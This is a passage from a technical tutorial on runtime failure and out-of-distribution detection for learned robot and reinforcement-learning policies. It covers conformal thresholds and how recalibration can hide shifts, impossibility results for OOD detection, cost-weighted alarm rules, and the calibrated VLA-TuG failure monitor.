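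Automatic recalibration can hide a shift entirely. Suppose the threshold is always the highest score from the latest 19 rollouts, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. A permanent shift then raises every score above all earlier ones. The first shifted rollout sets off the alarm and enters the calibration set. The next one sets off the alarm only if it scores higher still, which has a chance of 1 in 2, and the one after that has a chance of 1 in 3. Over the first 20 shifted rollouts, the expected number of alarms is

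$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{20} \approx 3.6.$$

From then on the alarm rate is 5% again, whereas the original threshold would have set off the alarm in all 20.

Leaving out the rollouts that set off an alarm makes false alarms more frequent, because every rollout added to the calibration set then scores no higher than the current threshold, so the threshold can only stay the same or fall. It is safer for a person to confirm that each rollout was normal before adding it, whether or not it set off an alarm. The designer can also keep the original threshold running alongside the new one to reveal slow changes.

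### Why normal runs can't limit the miss rate

Suppose a designer has chosen a score and a threshold using only normal rollouts, and the false-alarm rate is at most $\delta$. Now consider a shift that leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged. Because the alarm depends only on the scores,

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{shift}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{normal}) \le \delta,$$

and the miss rate is at least $1-\delta$. The designer can't correct for this in advance, since the normal data look the same whether or not such a shift is coming. No rule based only on normal data can therefore guarantee a miss rate below $1-\delta$ for every shift.

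This worst-case guarantee is no better than chance. An alarm that goes off at random in 5% of rollouts has a miss rate of 95% under every shift. A conformal threshold will usually do much better, but only because most shifts raise the scores. The moved coin in CoinRun could be an exception. A shift can even lower the scores. For example, a robot stuck in a familiar pose may have a low spread at every step.

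A different score might detect the moved coin, but the same argument would apply to it with another shift. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) studied when a detector trained only on normal data can approach the lowest possible error as the data grow, whichever of the shifts under consideration occurs. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), they prove that this is impossible in general if normal and shifted inputs can overlap, and that it can be impossible even without overlap. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, it is possible without overlap only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that we should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

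*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a lack of overlap between normal and unfamiliar inputs isn't enough to guarantee reliable detection, even if the designer can collect as much normal data as each case requires. A guarantee is possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every normal one. The detector can then accept anything within $\tau$ of a recorded normal example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the recordings cover more of the normal region. The paper also shows that certain assumptions about how smoothly the probability of normal or unfamiliar inputs varies can replace the gap.

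For a Q-value alarm, the gap would have to appear in the spread itself, because two very different inputs can have the same spread. A designer who knew that every shift would raise the spread above 2 could set the threshold at 2 and miss no shifts. To know this, the designer would need to understand the possible shifts or have examples of them, such as the invalid actions used for the robot task planner, because normal runs can't provide this knowledge.

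### Weighing false alarms against misses

If the designer did know how shifted scores were distributed, the best rule would follow from the costs of the two errors. Let $p_{\text{in}}(u)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(u)$ be the probability densities of the score $u$ in normal and shifted cases, and let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are shifted. A false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$, and a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$. For a given score, the expected costs of raising the alarm and of staying silent are proportional to

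$$C_{\text{false}}\,(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(u) \quad\text{and}\quad C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(u).$$

The alarm is worth raising when the second cost is larger, which happens when

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(u)}{p_{\text{in}}(u)} > \frac{C_{\text{false}}\,(1-\pi)}{C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi}.$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and one case in 1,000 is shifted, the alarm should go off when the score is at least 999/100, or about ten, times as likely in a shifted case as in a normal one.

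The designer can estimate $p_{\text{in}}$ from normal runs and can also estimate the costs, but $p_{\text{out}}$ and $\pi$ remain unknown without shifted data. The table shows how much these two unknowns matter when scores follow exponential distributions, the mean score in normal cases is 1, and the costs are the same as before.

| Mean shifted score | Share of cases shifted | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
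|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 82% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 3 | 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 20% | 42% |

In this example, changing the size of the shift halves the miss rate but hardly affects the best threshold, which depends much more on how often shifts occur. A conformal limit of 5% would give a threshold of 3.0, which is too low in the first two cases and too high in the third.

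A single threshold is best only if the ratio of the densities rises with the score. If a stuck robot has an unusually low spread, the best rule would also raise an alarm for very low scores. The cost of a miss should include only harm that an alarm could have prevented. With the moving box, stopping the robot arm would not have prevented most of the accidents.

### Adding recorded failures

Some 2026 monitors also use recordings of failed runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to train a failure detector, but set its threshold from successful runs alone. Training on failures can improve the score, but the guarantee still covers only false alarms.

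Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used failures to set the threshold as well. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, reads the internal activity of a robot's control network, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A detection counts only if the alarm comes no later than the moment when the failure becomes apparent. The calibration keeps a threshold $h$ only if the recordings support both a limit $\alpha$ on false alarms and a minimum rate $\beta$ of early detection:

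$$P\big(\text{false-alarm rate}(h) \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \text{early detection rate}(h) \ge \beta\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong, which the researchers set to 10%. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

The number of recorded failures limits the detection rate a designer can certify. Suppose the designer tests a single threshold and it catches all $n$ failures in time. If the true detection rate were 80%, the chance of this result would be $0.8^n$, which first drops below 10% at $n = 11$. Certifying a rate of 80% with 90% confidence therefore takes at least 11 failures, and more if the threshold misses any or the designer tests several thresholds.

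Podolinsky and colleagues trained 14 versions of the monitor on simulated tasks, holding back different tasks or data each time. For most targets, the method returned no threshold for four to seven of the versions. In every version that did get a threshold, both limits held on new runs of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of these versions and the early-detection limit in 57% to 90%, depending on the target.

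With a standard conformal threshold, the false-alarm limit held in 57% to 71% of versions on familiar tasks and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The familiar-task result is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which limits the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets. Individual thresholds often exceed that limit, as they did for 38% of sets in the earlier example. VLA-TuG requires 90% confidence in each threshold and refuses the hardest cases, so it should meet its limits more often.

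Recorded failures thus allow a guarantee about misses, but only for failures like those in the recordings. When the researchers held back every task that used a particular skill, such as pushing a button, VLA-TuG detected 39% of failures in time on tasks that needed that skill, compared with 68% on familiar tasks. Both figures are averages over false-alarm rates up to 40%.

A guaranteed detection rate also lets the designer estimate how often an alarm is right. If a share $\pi$ of runs fail,

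$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

In the experiments, this lower limit was between 58% and 71%, but it depends heavily on how common failures are. With a false-alarm limit of 20% and a minimum detection rate of 60%, it is 75% if half of all runs fail but only 3% if one run in 100 fails. Even at 3%, stopping the robot would still be worthwhile under the cost rule if a missed failure cost more than 33 times as much as an unnecessary stop.
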